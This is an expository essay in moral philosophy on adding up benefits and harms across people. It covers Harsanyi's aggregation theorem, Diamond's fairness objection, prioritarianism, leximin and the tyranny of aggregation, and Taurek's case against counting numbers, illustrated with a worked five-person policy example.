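The threshold version is the most tempting, since many people feel that nothing could make up for years of torture. Ord's argument against it starts with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which neighboring pains differ so little that a person could barely tell them apart. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, the agony is only finitely many times worse than the pinprick. For example, with 100 steps and each pain twice as bad as the one below, the agony is as bad as 2<sup>100</sup> pinpricks, a huge but finite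 number. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so some vastly larger amount should outweigh the agony. To resist this, a defender has to say that a barely noticeable increase in pain can make it infinitely worse, that adding one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness can add only a limited amount of value. Ord finds all three hard to believe but concedes that someone might accept one of them. The third seems less strange than he suggests, because people already disagree about whether a thousand equally happy planets would be a thousand times as good as one.

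Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory as a basis for benevolence. He thought two versions based on people's preferences deserved more study, but neither differs fundamentally from classical utilitarianism.

Even critics concede that Popper's advice has practical merit. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, rejects the prevention of misery as an ultimate principle in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. But he recommends it as a rule of thumb, because people agree more easily about which miseries to avoid than about which goods to promote. Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but both would choose a visit to the dentist over chronic toothache. Such agreement is promising for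 a shared criterion, but people who agree that toothache is bad can still disagree about how much library funding to give up to pay for dentists.

### What counts as a harm

In the scores for X, Y and Z, "harm" means a loss of well-being, while for Popper it means suffering. The difference matters for Smart's objection. Painlessly killing A to E would prevent all their future suffering, but each of them would lose 20 points, or 100 in total. Someone who means loss by "harm" can therefore condemn the killing as by far the most harmful option.

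But a loss is always relative to a baseline, the situation used for comparison. If the government chooses Z, A stays at 20 points, which is no loss compared with the present but is 20 points worse than if the government had chosen Y. Whether A has suffered a harm or only missed a benefit therefore depends on which baseline we use.

*Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts* (Kim, 2025) discusses an early example, in which a man cuts off a finger to save his wrist. The Mohist writer calls this choosing the greater benefit when one thinks in terms of benefit, and the lesser harm when one thinks in terms of harm. The man has lost a finger compared with having a healthy hand, but he has kept nearly all of his hand compared with losing it at the wrist. J. J. C. Smart noticed a similar problem with universities. People establish them partly for the happiness of understanding the world, but one could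 just as well call that removing the unhappiness of ignorance. He concluded that "suffering" in Popper's formula had to mean misery with actual pain, because otherwise every benefit would count as the removal of some harm.

For a man deciding about his own finger the wording makes no difference, since he should cut it off either way. It does make a difference once harms count for more than benefits. The next table gives the scores for Y and Z when the baseline is the present, when Z is already in force, and when Y is already in force:

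| Baseline | Score of Y | Score of Z | Y beats Z when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 20 − 4*k* | 6 | *k* is below 3.5 |
| Z | 20 − 10*k* | 0 | *k* is below 2 |
| Y | 0 | 10 − 20*k* | *k* is above 0.5 |

With *k* at 3, Y is the right choice from the present, but Z is the right choice if people already have Z, even though the starting point doesn't change how well off any of the five people would end up under either policy. Only the sum rule, with *k* at 1, gives the same result from every baseline, with Y beating Z by 10 points.

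A supporter of extra weight for harm therefore has to defend a baseline as well as a number. The present is the obvious choice, but it would give slaveholders' losses from abolition the same extra weight as anyone else's losses. Another is what would have happened if the government had done nothing, but it is unclear what "nothing" would be for a government that already runs the schools and hospitals. A third is what people have a right to, but that requires settling the argument about rights first. One could also drop the fixed baseline and compare the policies with each other, as philosophers do when they ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects. But a weighted score then gives no stable answer, because for any *k* above 2, switching from Z to Y does more weighted harm than good, and so does switching back.

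## Adding up benefits and harms across people

The sum rule ranks Y above Z whatever baseline people use, but this consistency doesn't show that the rule is right. Its supporters also need a reason for adding benefits and harms across people, and for a long time they hardly offered one. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person, but he never tried to justify the summing, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

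The economist John Harsanyi had already argued from what an observer would prefer with an equal chance of being anyone, but the theorem in his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, needs no such observer. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) think Harsanyi's work may be the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. They think philosophers neglected it because of the mathematics, but the mathematics is short for two people.

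### Three premises about risk

The theorem concerns prospects, meaning options with uncertain results, such as a treatment that has a 50 percent chance of working. It has three premises:

- Individual good: for each person, the ranking of prospects from worse to better satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.
- Overall good: the ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the same axioms.
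- Pareto for prospects: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

There are four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of something else into two prospects doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

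If a person's ranking satisfies these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that better prospects have higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. We find the utilities by comparing gambles. Suppose Ann's utility is 0 without treatment and 10 with a complete cure. If partial relief for certain is as good for her as a 40 percent chance of the cure, partial relief has a utility of 4.

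### From the premises to a sum

Suppose Ann and Bob both have a utility of 0 without treatment. Treatment would raise Ann to 10 and Bob to 6. A hospital can toss a coin in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat together | Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Treat separately | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 6 |

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of treatment under either prospect. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto premise, equally good overall.

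The premise about overall good lets us give each outcome an overall value. Let the value of treating nobody be 0. "Treat together" is then worth half the value of treating both, and "treat separately" is worth half the value of treating Ann alone plus half the value of treating Bob alone. Since the two prospects are equally good, the value of treating both must equal the value of treating Ann alone plus the value of treating Bob alone. We reached this result without any premise about adding one person's good to another's.

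The overall value of a benefit to Ann is also proportional to her utility. A coin toss for 10 is exactly as good for her as a certain 5, and Bob's situation is the same either way, so giving Ann 5 must be worth half as much overall as giving her 10. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The overall value is therefore a fixed weight times Ann's utility plus a fixed weight times Bob's. For any number of people, as Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem,

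W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where W is the overall value, each U is one person's utility, each weight a is positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The three premises about risk allow unequal weights. A ranking can satisfy all three and still count a king's headache a hundred times as much as a subject's. To exclude such rankings, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If everyone's utility is on the same scale, Ann at 1 and Bob at 0 must then be as good as Ann at 0 and Bob at 1. The formula gives the first outcome a value of a₁ + b and the second a₂ + b, so the weights must be equal. Equal consideration alone doesn't lead to adding, but it does when combined with the three premises.

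Anyone who refuses to add must therefore reject one of the premises. Suppose an egalitarian thinks it is better for Ann and Bob to have 4 each than for one to have 10 and the other 0. Now suppose a coin toss would decide which of them gets the 10. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, which is better for both than a certain 4, so by the Pareto premise it is better overall. But the egalitarian thinks both possible results are worse than 4 each, so by the premise about overall good the toss must be worse.

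### When a gamble is better for everyone

The egalitarian will probably reject the Pareto premise. He can accept that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, but deny that a prospect is better if it is better for everyone. A judgment is ex ante if it depends on each person's prospects beforehand, and ex post if it depends on what actually happens to people. Judged ex post, the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. The egalitarian would choose 4 each if he knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails, so it seems odd that not knowing should change his mind. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who reject the premise and think we should decide as we would with full information.

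Utilitarians reply that Ann and Bob would both have reason to ask for the toss, and that refusing it would not be for the sake of either. Harsanyi wanted moral judgments to depend on what is good for individuals, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The reply is persuasive before the toss, but less so afterwards to the loser, who has 0 and could have had 4.

A different problem arises when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob bet against each other through a bookmaker who takes a fee, so the winner gains 8 points and the loser loses 10. Each is 80 percent sure of winning, so each expects to gain 4.4 points (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10). If we judge prospects by their own beliefs, the bet is better for both, even though their total falls by 2 points whoever wins.

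Mongin and Pivato show that this problem is general. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, Harsanyi's premises contradict each other, unless the two never rank any prospects alike. They think this casts doubt on any use of the theorem, because economists usually assume that people form their own probabilities. The utilitarian can avoid the contradiction by reading the premises, as Greaves does, as claims about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance of winning, each of them loses 1 point on average from the bet, however confident they are. That answer works for a moral criterion as long as there is one right set of probabilities. It is harder to apply in politics, where people often disagree about the evidence too.

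### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about overall good. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, illustrates the objection with one kidney and two people who need it. Each would have a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either person produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin produces an expected total of 1, so by the theorem all three options are equally good. Yet many people would say the hospital should toss the coin. Diamond's reason, quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, was that people should get a "fair shake".

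His objection conflicts with independence, which implies that if giving the kidney to one person is exactly as good as giving it to the other, tossing a fair coin to decide is exactly as good as either. The Pareto premise doesn't settle whether the toss is equally good, because compared with giving the kidney to the first person outright, the toss makes her prospects worse and the second person's better.

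The disagreement matters more when the benefits aren't exactly equal. If the kidney is worth 10 points to one person and 9 to the other, the sum rule requires the hospital to give it to the first. The second gets no chance, even though a coin toss would lower the average benefit by only half a point.

One utilitarian reply is that tossing a coin is often a good procedure, since it stops officials from favoring their friends and makes the loser less resentful. That explains why hospitals might use lotteries, but Diamond could describe a case where nobody is biased and nobody will find out how the hospital decided.

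Another reply concerns what happens after the toss. Suppose the first person wins, but the surgeon hasn't started yet. If a toss is better than giving someone the kidney outright, the hospital should apparently toss again, and again after that. Diamond's supporter will say that the second person has already had her chance. This is sensible, but it means that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over.

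The best utilitarian reply accepts that difference and includes it in the sum. If being passed over without a chance makes a person worse off by 0.1 points, giving the kidney away outright produces 0.9 and tossing the coin produces 1. The sum rule then favors the coin without breaking any premise. *Fairness and risk attitudes* warns that it remains unclear how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Redescribing them could also make the premise empty, because someone who can do so whenever a ranking looks wrong will never find a counterexample. And if the person passed over is no worse off, the utilitarian has to say that tossing the coin is no better than giving the kidney away outright.

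### Whether utility is well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which does not dispute the premises. The utilities added in Harsanyi's theorem come from comparing gambles, and they might not match the amounts of well-being that the sum rule adds.

Suppose we can measure Ann's well-being independently, and that 4 points for certain is better for her than a coin toss between 10 and 0. Her utilities then can't equal her well-being, because the toss would have the higher expected utility, 5. They might instead equal the square root of her well-being, an example Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use. The certain 4 then has a utility of 2, and the toss has an expected utility of about 1.6.

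If Bob's utilities work the same way, the ranking of the earlier outcomes reverses:

| Outcome | Total well-being | Total utility (square roots) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 4, Bob 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ann 10, Bob 0 | 10 | about 3.2 |

Harsanyi's premises and impartiality all hold here, but the more equal outcome is better even though it has less well-being. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The theorem therefore links how cautious to be about risks to one person's well-being with how much to care about inequality between people.

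Sen's point is logically correct. To get from the theorem to the sum rule, a utilitarian also needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. The philosopher John Broome admits that this looks implausible at first, because it makes a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it exactly as good as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for the hypothesis. Given impartiality and the rest of the theorem, the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This seems a weak reason, since a moderate amount of caution could also be correct for everyone.

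Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being comes in definite amounts before anyone chooses how to measure it. She imagines people moving cubic packages through doorways of different widths. They can tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, people may agree that one life is better than another even if there is no fact about how much better it is. If so, Harsanyi was free to define the amounts by comparing gambles, and he had not confused utility with some other quantity.

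Sen thought he could judge amounts of well-being by introspection. Harsanyi replied that refusing to call the utilities "welfare" would only disguise that one was a utilitarian. Greaves may be right that neither had a fixed quantity in mind, but her defense makes the sum rule less distinctive. If we define a point of well-being by comparing gambles, many prioritarians can accept the rule by measuring well-being differently. We could also define a point in other ways, such as by asking how many years in poor health are as good for someone as one year in good health. Y's 10-point lead over Z in the five-person example counts in Y's favor only if the points are the right thing to add.

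### Comparing different people

Even if Ann's utilities measure her well-being and Bob's measure his, the two scales may not match. Suppose a nurse has one free hour, which would give Ann 3 points or Bob 2. The sum rule favors Ann. But we could double every number on Bob's scale without changing how he ranks any gamble. The hour would then give him 4 points, and the sum rule would favor him. The three premises don't determine which scale is right. Greaves accepts that without a further assumption the theorem supports at most a weighted sum, and Mongin and Pivato note that different observers could use different weights.

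Harsanyi answered that anyone who satisfies the premises and is impartial must act as if they were comparing people's well-being, even if such comparisons have no factual basis. This doesn't help the nurse choose a scale, because she would be acting as if she had compared people's well-being whichever scale she used.

A bolder answer is that we can make these comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them using Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice can serve as a unit. If that unit counts the same for everyone, we can compare two people's gains by counting the units in each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the awkward consequence that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement. If Ann can notice ten units between her pain and complete relief, and Bob only five, curing Ann does twice as much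 good as curing Bob. It is not obvious that Bob's pain matters less because he notices fewer differences in it.

Rough comparisons are much easier. Nearly everyone would agree that a broken leg is worse for Ann than a stubbed toe is for Bob. The sum rule often needs more precise comparisons, especially between small effects on millions of people and large effects on a few. But a rule that favors the worst off also requires comparing people, to identify who is worst off.

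### Rawls and the separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that the sum rule treats many people as if they were one. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a year of toothache, because she will benefit herself. But under policy Y, B loses a point so that A can gain 20, and A's gain does nothing for B.

Utilitarians reply that they accept that A and B are different people but deny that this gives B a veto. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need accepts that it is sometimes right to make one person worse off to benefit another. Their argument shows that some uncompensated losses are acceptable, but not that adding up benefits and harms is the right way to decide which ones. Someone who refuses to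 add can support the tax because each poor person gains more than each rich person loses.

Harsanyi's theorem is a better reply because its premises keep people separate. Each person has their own ranking of prospects, and the adding comes from the mathematics of probability rather than from an assumption that one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

Gustafsson, in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* (2021), goes further and does without probability. He is answering critics such as the philosopher John Taurek, who denies that different people's losses add up to a bigger loss. Suppose Ann can have 4 points, or Bob and Cat can have 3 each. The sum rule favors Bob and Cat, by 6 to 4. Gustafsson reaches the same answer without comparing any group's total with anything. In the next table, the numbers in brackets are the levels of Ann, Bob and Cat, in that order:

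| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2) is as good as (0, 2, 2) | Ann and Bob have only swapped places |
| 2 | (4, 0, 0) is as good as (2, 2, 0) | Each person has the same amount at stake as in step 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 2, 2) | Ann and Cat have only swapped places |
| 4 | (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2) | Bob and Cat are better off, and Ann is no worse off |
| 5 | (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0) | Steps 2, 3 and 4, by transitivity |

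Step 2 uses a principle Gustafsson calls Supervenience on Individual Stakes. Under this principle, if each person would gain or lose the same amount in one choice as in another, the options in the first choice are equally good exactly when the options in the second are. In both step 1 and step 2, Ann has 2 points more under the first option than under the second, Bob has 2 points fewer, and Cat's level is the same under both.

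Gustafsson proves that this principle and the three others in the table together imply the sum rule's entire ranking of outcomes, provided that the same finite group of two or more people exists in every outcome. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, the proof doesn't assume completeness. This is an advantage because a life as a musician and a life as a doctor might be so different that neither is better for Ann, yet they aren't exactly equally good for her.

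This argument answers the complaint that the sum rule can be justified only by treating separate people as one. It is less effective against someone who dislikes the rule's verdicts, because they can deny step 2. An egalitarian will say that going from (4, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0) makes two people equal, while going from (2, 0, 2) to (0, 2, 2) only changes who has nothing. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians reject the principle.

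Another critic might look only at the largest loss any one person would suffer. Ann would lose 4 points if she weren't helped, while Bob and Cat would lose only 3 each. This critic can therefore accept the first four steps but not the conclusion, so she has to give up transitivity.

### What a critic of the sum rule must give up

Defenders of the sum rule can use the five-person example to argue that Y is better than Z, and anyone who disagrees has to reject a step in the argument. Imagine five versions of Y, in which A, B, C, D and E take turns as the person who rises to 40 while the others fall to 19. A fair lottery between the versions gives each person an expected level of 23.2. Under Z, D and E have 23 and the others have 20, so the lottery is better for all five people. By impartiality, the five versions are equally good, so the lottery is exactly as good as any one of them, and Y must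 therefore be better than Z.

A critic can resist at several points:

- They can deny that points of well-being are utilities, and say that a certain 23 is better for D than a one-in-five chance of 40 and otherwise 19. This blocks the argument but doesn't make Z better. If utility is the square root of well-being, Y still has the higher total, by about 23.8 to 23.0, so the critic needs to be considerably more cautious than that.
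- They can reject the Pareto premise, and refuse a lottery that is better for every one of the five.
- They can follow Diamond and say that a lottery between equally good outcomes is better than any of them. They may then favor the lottery over Z, but once they know who has won, they will wish they had chosen Z.
- They can deny that anyone can compare different people's well-being. But then they have no grounds for ranking the five versions equally, and no obvious grounds for ranking Z above Y either.
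- They can reject impartiality, which few critics of the sum rule want to do.

People who think no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering could also resist the argument by rejecting continuity. They must then object to even the smallest risk of such suffering, whatever the benefit. Every car journey carries some risk of an agonizing injury, so this would rule out driving to a party.

The headcount rule fares worse. It ranks X above the present because four people gain and one loses. A fair lottery between five versions of X, each with a different loser, would give each person an expected level of 19.6, below the 20 they have now. Under the headcount rule, every version is an improvement, so by the premise about overall good the lottery must be an improvement too, although it makes all five people's prospects worse.

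## Giving priority to those who are worst off

Many people who prefer Z to Y in the five-person example would say they do so because the worst-off people do better under Z. This reasoning follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst-off person is best off. The worst-off person has 10 points under X, 19 under Y and 20 under Z, so Z is the maximin choice.

Maximin ignores everyone except the worst off. The lowest level is 20 both under Z and if the government does nothing, so maximin ranks Z no higher than the present, even though Z gives D and E 3 points each and makes nobody worse off. Leximin solves this by comparing the second worst off when the worst off in two options are equally well off, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. Z and the present are equal at the three lowest ranks, but the fourth-lowest level is 23 under Z and 20 at present, so leximin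 ranks Z higher.

People usually read Rawls's difference principle, which puts the least advantaged first, as leximin. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group that includes more people than just the very worst off.

### Being badly off and having a lot to lose

Maximin and leximin depend on how well off people end up, not on how much they stand to lose. The two are easy to confuse because, in most rescue examples, the person who will die without help has the most to lose and would also end up worst off.

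In *Innumerate Ethics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) used an example to separate having the most to lose from being the worst off. One person has arthritis and will go blind unless we help him. Many other people are already blind and will get arthritis unless we help them instead. The person with arthritis has the most to lose, because blindness is worse than arthritis. But he would not end up worse off than the others would, since anyone we fail to help will have both conditions. Parfit's second example has the same structure, with one deaf person facing paralysis and any number of paralyzed people facing deafness.

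Suppose a healthy life has 20 points, arthritis takes away 4 and blindness takes away 10:

| | The one | Each of the many |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent his blindness | 16 | 6 |
| Prevent their arthritis | 6 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, it is better to prevent the arthritis if there are at least three blind people, because three gains of 4 add up to more than one gain of 10. Under leximin, two blind people are enough, because preventing the arthritis leaves only one person at 6 instead of at least two. Maximin ranks the two options equally, because somebody ends up at 6 either way. Someone who considers only the largest individual loss would prevent the blindness, however many blind people there are.

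Many people think we should save one person from a great harm rather than any number of people from much smaller harms. Parfit argues that anyone who would prevent the arthritis doesn't really believe this. They may believe instead that the worst off should come first, and may not have noticed the difference because both views give the same answer in the usual examples.

We also need to decide over what period to compare people. In another of Parfit's cases, many people were in agony yesterday and one person had minor pain. Today we can spare that one person a day of agony, or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. If we counted only today, the one person would be worst off. Parfit thinks past suffering counts too. Over the two days, anyone we fail to help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain.

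### Prioritarianism

Leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits to them, so a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller benefit to the worst off. On this view, benefits to the better off count for less, much as extra money does less for the rich, a comparison Parfit (1995) makes in *Equality or Priority?*

A family of formulas shows how much difference the extra weight makes:

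W = Σ u<sup>1−g</sup> / (1 − g)

Here u is one person's well-being, which must be above zero, and Σ means we add the results for everyone. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so we use the natural logarithm of u instead. A higher g gives more priority to people who are worse off. An extra point for someone at 10 counts 2<sup>g</sup> times as much as an extra point for someone at 20. The two points count equally at g = 0, while the point for the person at 10 counts twice as much at g = 1 and eight times as much at g = 3.

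The raw scores are hard to interpret, so the next table converts each one into the level of well-being that would produce the same score if all five people had it.

| g | X | Y | Z | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum rule) | 19.6 | 23.2 | 21.2 | Y |
| 1 | 18.8 | 22.1 | 21.1 | Y |
| 2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | Y, narrowly |
| 3 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 21.1 | Z |
| Very large | Nearly 10 | Nearly 19 | Nearly 20 | Z |

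Y and Z tie when g is about 2.2. As g grows, the ranking approaches leximin. A prioritarian therefore can't choose between Y and Z without deciding how strong the priority should be, and Parfit says only that we must use our judgment. Health services face a similar question when they give extra weight to severe illness.

Prioritarians still add up benefits and losses across people, however large g is. Suppose E falls from 20 to 10 so that other people can rise from 20 to 20.01. Under the sum rule, this is an improvement if more than 1,000 people gain. At g = 3 it takes about 3,000 people, and at g = 10 about 114,000. At any finite g, some number of tiny benefits will outweigh E's loss, so someone who thinks no number of headaches could outweigh a death has to reject prioritarianism as well as the sum rule.

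Like the egalitarian who refused Ann and Bob's coin toss, prioritarians sometimes reject a prospect that is better for everyone. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts this when we know that the prospect would leave someone badly off. But he also accepts it in a case where two strangers, Tom and Ted, are equally likely to be both at 10 or both at 80. One act would raise them to 20 if they are at 10, and the other would raise them to 91 if they are at 80. The second gives both men better prospects, since each has an even chance of gaining 11 points instead of 10, but Parfit would still choose the first. Here neither man gains at the other's expense, so it is harder to see for whose sake we would refuse them the better prospect.

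### Equality and levelling down

Prioritarians give E extra weight because E has few points, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compares this with mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, even if nobody is below them. Egalitarians care about how people compare with each other, and many think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others.

The levelling-down objection targets this belief. Suppose the government has adopted Z, and D and E then each lose 3 points to an illness. Everyone is now at 20, so the inequality is gone. An egalitarian must say that the illness made things better in one way, even though it helped nobody. In Parfit's starker example, some people can see well and others are partly blind, and an egalitarian must say that it would be better in one way if everyone became completely blind.

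Most egalitarians reply that they care about well-being as well as equality, so they can still call the illness bad on balance. Parfit defends this reply against the charge that it makes equality trivial. If everyone is at 100 and half the people rise to 200, an egalitarian can accept the inequality because of the large gain in well-being. But she can still reject a change that raises half the people to 200 and lowers the other half to 70, even though the average rises from 100 to 135.

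The reply does not fully answer the objection, because egalitarians still have to say that the illness is good in one way. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this. In a passage Parfit quotes, he says a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but denies that we should blind everybody, because "equality is not all that matters". In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

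Other egalitarians avoid the problem by objecting to unequal treatment rather than to inequality itself. They may think a government should give people equal shares, without thinking an outcome is worse because some people have less. But they then have less reason to object to inequalities that nobody caused, such as some people being born healthier than others.

### A trivial gain at any cost

Leximin doesn't recommend levelling down when it helps nobody, but it can recommend something nearly as bad, which is imposing large losses on many people to give the worst-off person a tiny gain. Suppose policy X is in force, with E at 10 and the four others at 22. A new policy would raise E to 10.1 and lower each of the others to 11. The total would fall from 98 to 54.1, but leximin requires the change because E would gain a tenth of a point. It would still require the change if a million people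 had to fall from 22 to 11.

A defender of leximin can reply that such choices are rare. If the others can give up 11 points each, the government can probably find a way to pass more than a tenth of a point to E, and leximin would rank that option higher. This reply works when the benefit is money, but not when it is an expensive treatment that barely helps a patient with an incurable disease.

A stronger reply is that people who reject leximin have to accept something else they dislike. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden defended a version of this claim in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). They use "the tyranny of aggregation" for the view that a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Anyone who rejects that view, and also accepts a plausible condition about copying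 populations, must accept maximin. Maximin gives the worst off full priority, even if a tiny gain to them requires large sacrifices from any number of other people, which Fleurbaey and Tungodden call the tyranny of non-aggregation.

### Why the two tyrannies are hard to escape

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, restate the result as a conflict between five conditions:

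- Priority: for any gain to a worst-off person, there is a loss so small that the gain matters more, however many of the best-off people suffer that loss.
- Aggregation: if one person's loss is small enough and everyone else's gains are large enough, the change is an improvement.
- Replication invariance: copying every person the same number of times doesn't change which distribution is better.
- Weak Pareto: a distribution is better if everyone is better off.
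- Acyclicity: if one distribution is better than a second, the second better than a third, and so on, the last is not better than the first.

No ranking satisfies all five. The sum rule and prioritarianism violate priority, and leximin violates aggregation.

The conflict arises even without weak Pareto. Suppose that raising one person from 0 to 3 matters more than a loss of 1 point each for any number of people who stay above 80. We start with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. We raise one poor person to 3 and take 1 point from each of the 400 rich people, which is an improvement by the priority condition. After we do the same for each of the other 99 poor people, 100 people are at 3 and 400 are at 100. Every step was an improvement, so by acyclicity the starting point is not better than the end.

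In a group of five with the same proportions, one person is at 3 and four are at 100. If the first person falls to 0, the other four can each rise to 200. Suppose the aggregation condition counts a loss of 3 as small enough, and gains of 100 as large enough, for the change to be an improvement. Copying each person 100 times then makes the original starting point better than the end, which contradicts the first result.

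The conflict arises because the same 400 people each lose one point of well-being at every step. Each loss is small, but after 100 steps they have each lost half their well-being, while each poor person has gained only 3 points. This counts against the priority condition, because a government that followed it one case at a time could produce this outcome. The aggregation condition's implication for the group of five is much easier to accept.

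Someone who wants to keep both conditions can give up replication invariance. The geometric Gini rule does this by giving the best-off person's points a weight of 1 and doubling the weight for each next person down, so the worst-off person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. In the five-person example, Z scores 629, Y 610 and X 490. But the rule ranks two people at 3 and 10 above two people at 5 each, by 16 to 15. When there are two of each person, the ranking reverses, by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest that inequality might be more alarming in a larger population, but they find replication invariance compelling.

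In large populations, a similar rule with gentler weights can still give too little weight to large gains for many people. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2025) considers a rule that adds up the square roots of people's well-being, with the weight falling by about 1 percent at each rank. If a million people are at 100 each, this rule says it would be wrong to lower one person to 90 to raise 999,000 others to 300. Sakamoto instead proposes a rule that combines the average with extra weight for people below a threshold and adjusts the balance to the size of the population. Under this rule, large gains for a big enough share of the population can outweigh one person's small loss. But he admits that it can also favor a great sacrifice, such as letting one person fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200.

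Another response is to limit aggregation to people below a poverty line. We first minimize the total shortfall below the line, with extra weight for the poorest, and consider benefits above it only to break ties. Large gains for many poor people can then outweigh a small loss to another poor person. But a tiny gain for one person just below the line can also justify bringing everyone else down to it.

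The last option is to give up acyclicity. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a model that compares two options at a time and chooses the one against which the strongest individual complaint is weaker. A person's complaint against an option is what they would lose from it compared with the other, with extra weight if they are badly off. If complaints are measured as differences between square roots, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). The third person's complaint is about 0.25 in the first comparison and 0.88 in the second, both less than the complaint of 1 from someone who would be left at 0. In the third comparison it is about 1.13, which is greater than 1, so the third person's preferred option wins. Measuring each person's complaint against the best they could get from any available option removes the cycle, but then the choice between two options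 can depend on whether a third is available.

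## Refusing to add: what can be justified to each person

If only the strongest complaint on each side matters, one person with a lot to lose can outweigh any number of people with less to lose. But when everyone stands to lose the same amount, most people would save the larger group. The philosopher John Taurek denied that they have to. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) discusses a choice about a scarce drug. As *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) describes the case, David will die unless he gets the whole supply, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. All six are strangers to the drug's owner, who has promised them nothing.

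Taurek thought she may save either David or the five, and has no duty to choose the five just because there are more of them. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that, on this view, she still may not leave the drug in a drawer. She also may not save one of the five and throw away the rest of the drug, because saving the other four as well would make nobody worse off.

### Taurek's arguments

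Taurek argued that if David owned the drug, he could drink all of it without doing wrong, even though it would have saved five other people. Taurek inferred that anyone else may give it to him. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university teaching notes, compares the helper to an accomplice. If David and a helper would act wrongly by saving David together, David would presumably act wrongly by doing the same thing alone. But David does no wrong alone, so the helper does no wrong either.

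In a similar argument, Taurek imagined that the owner knows and likes David, though they aren't close friends and she owes him nothing. He thought she may save David instead of the five. But a real duty to save five lives could hardly disappear just because she likes someone, so he concluded that she has no such duty when all six are strangers.

Taurek also denied that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. David's death is worse for David, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, but Taurek saw no other point of view from which the five deaths are simply worse. He thought that fifty people's mild headaches likewise do not add up to a migraine, because none of the fifty has one. He called it "outrageous" for a crowd facing small pains to ask one person to think of "the awful sum of pain" on their side.

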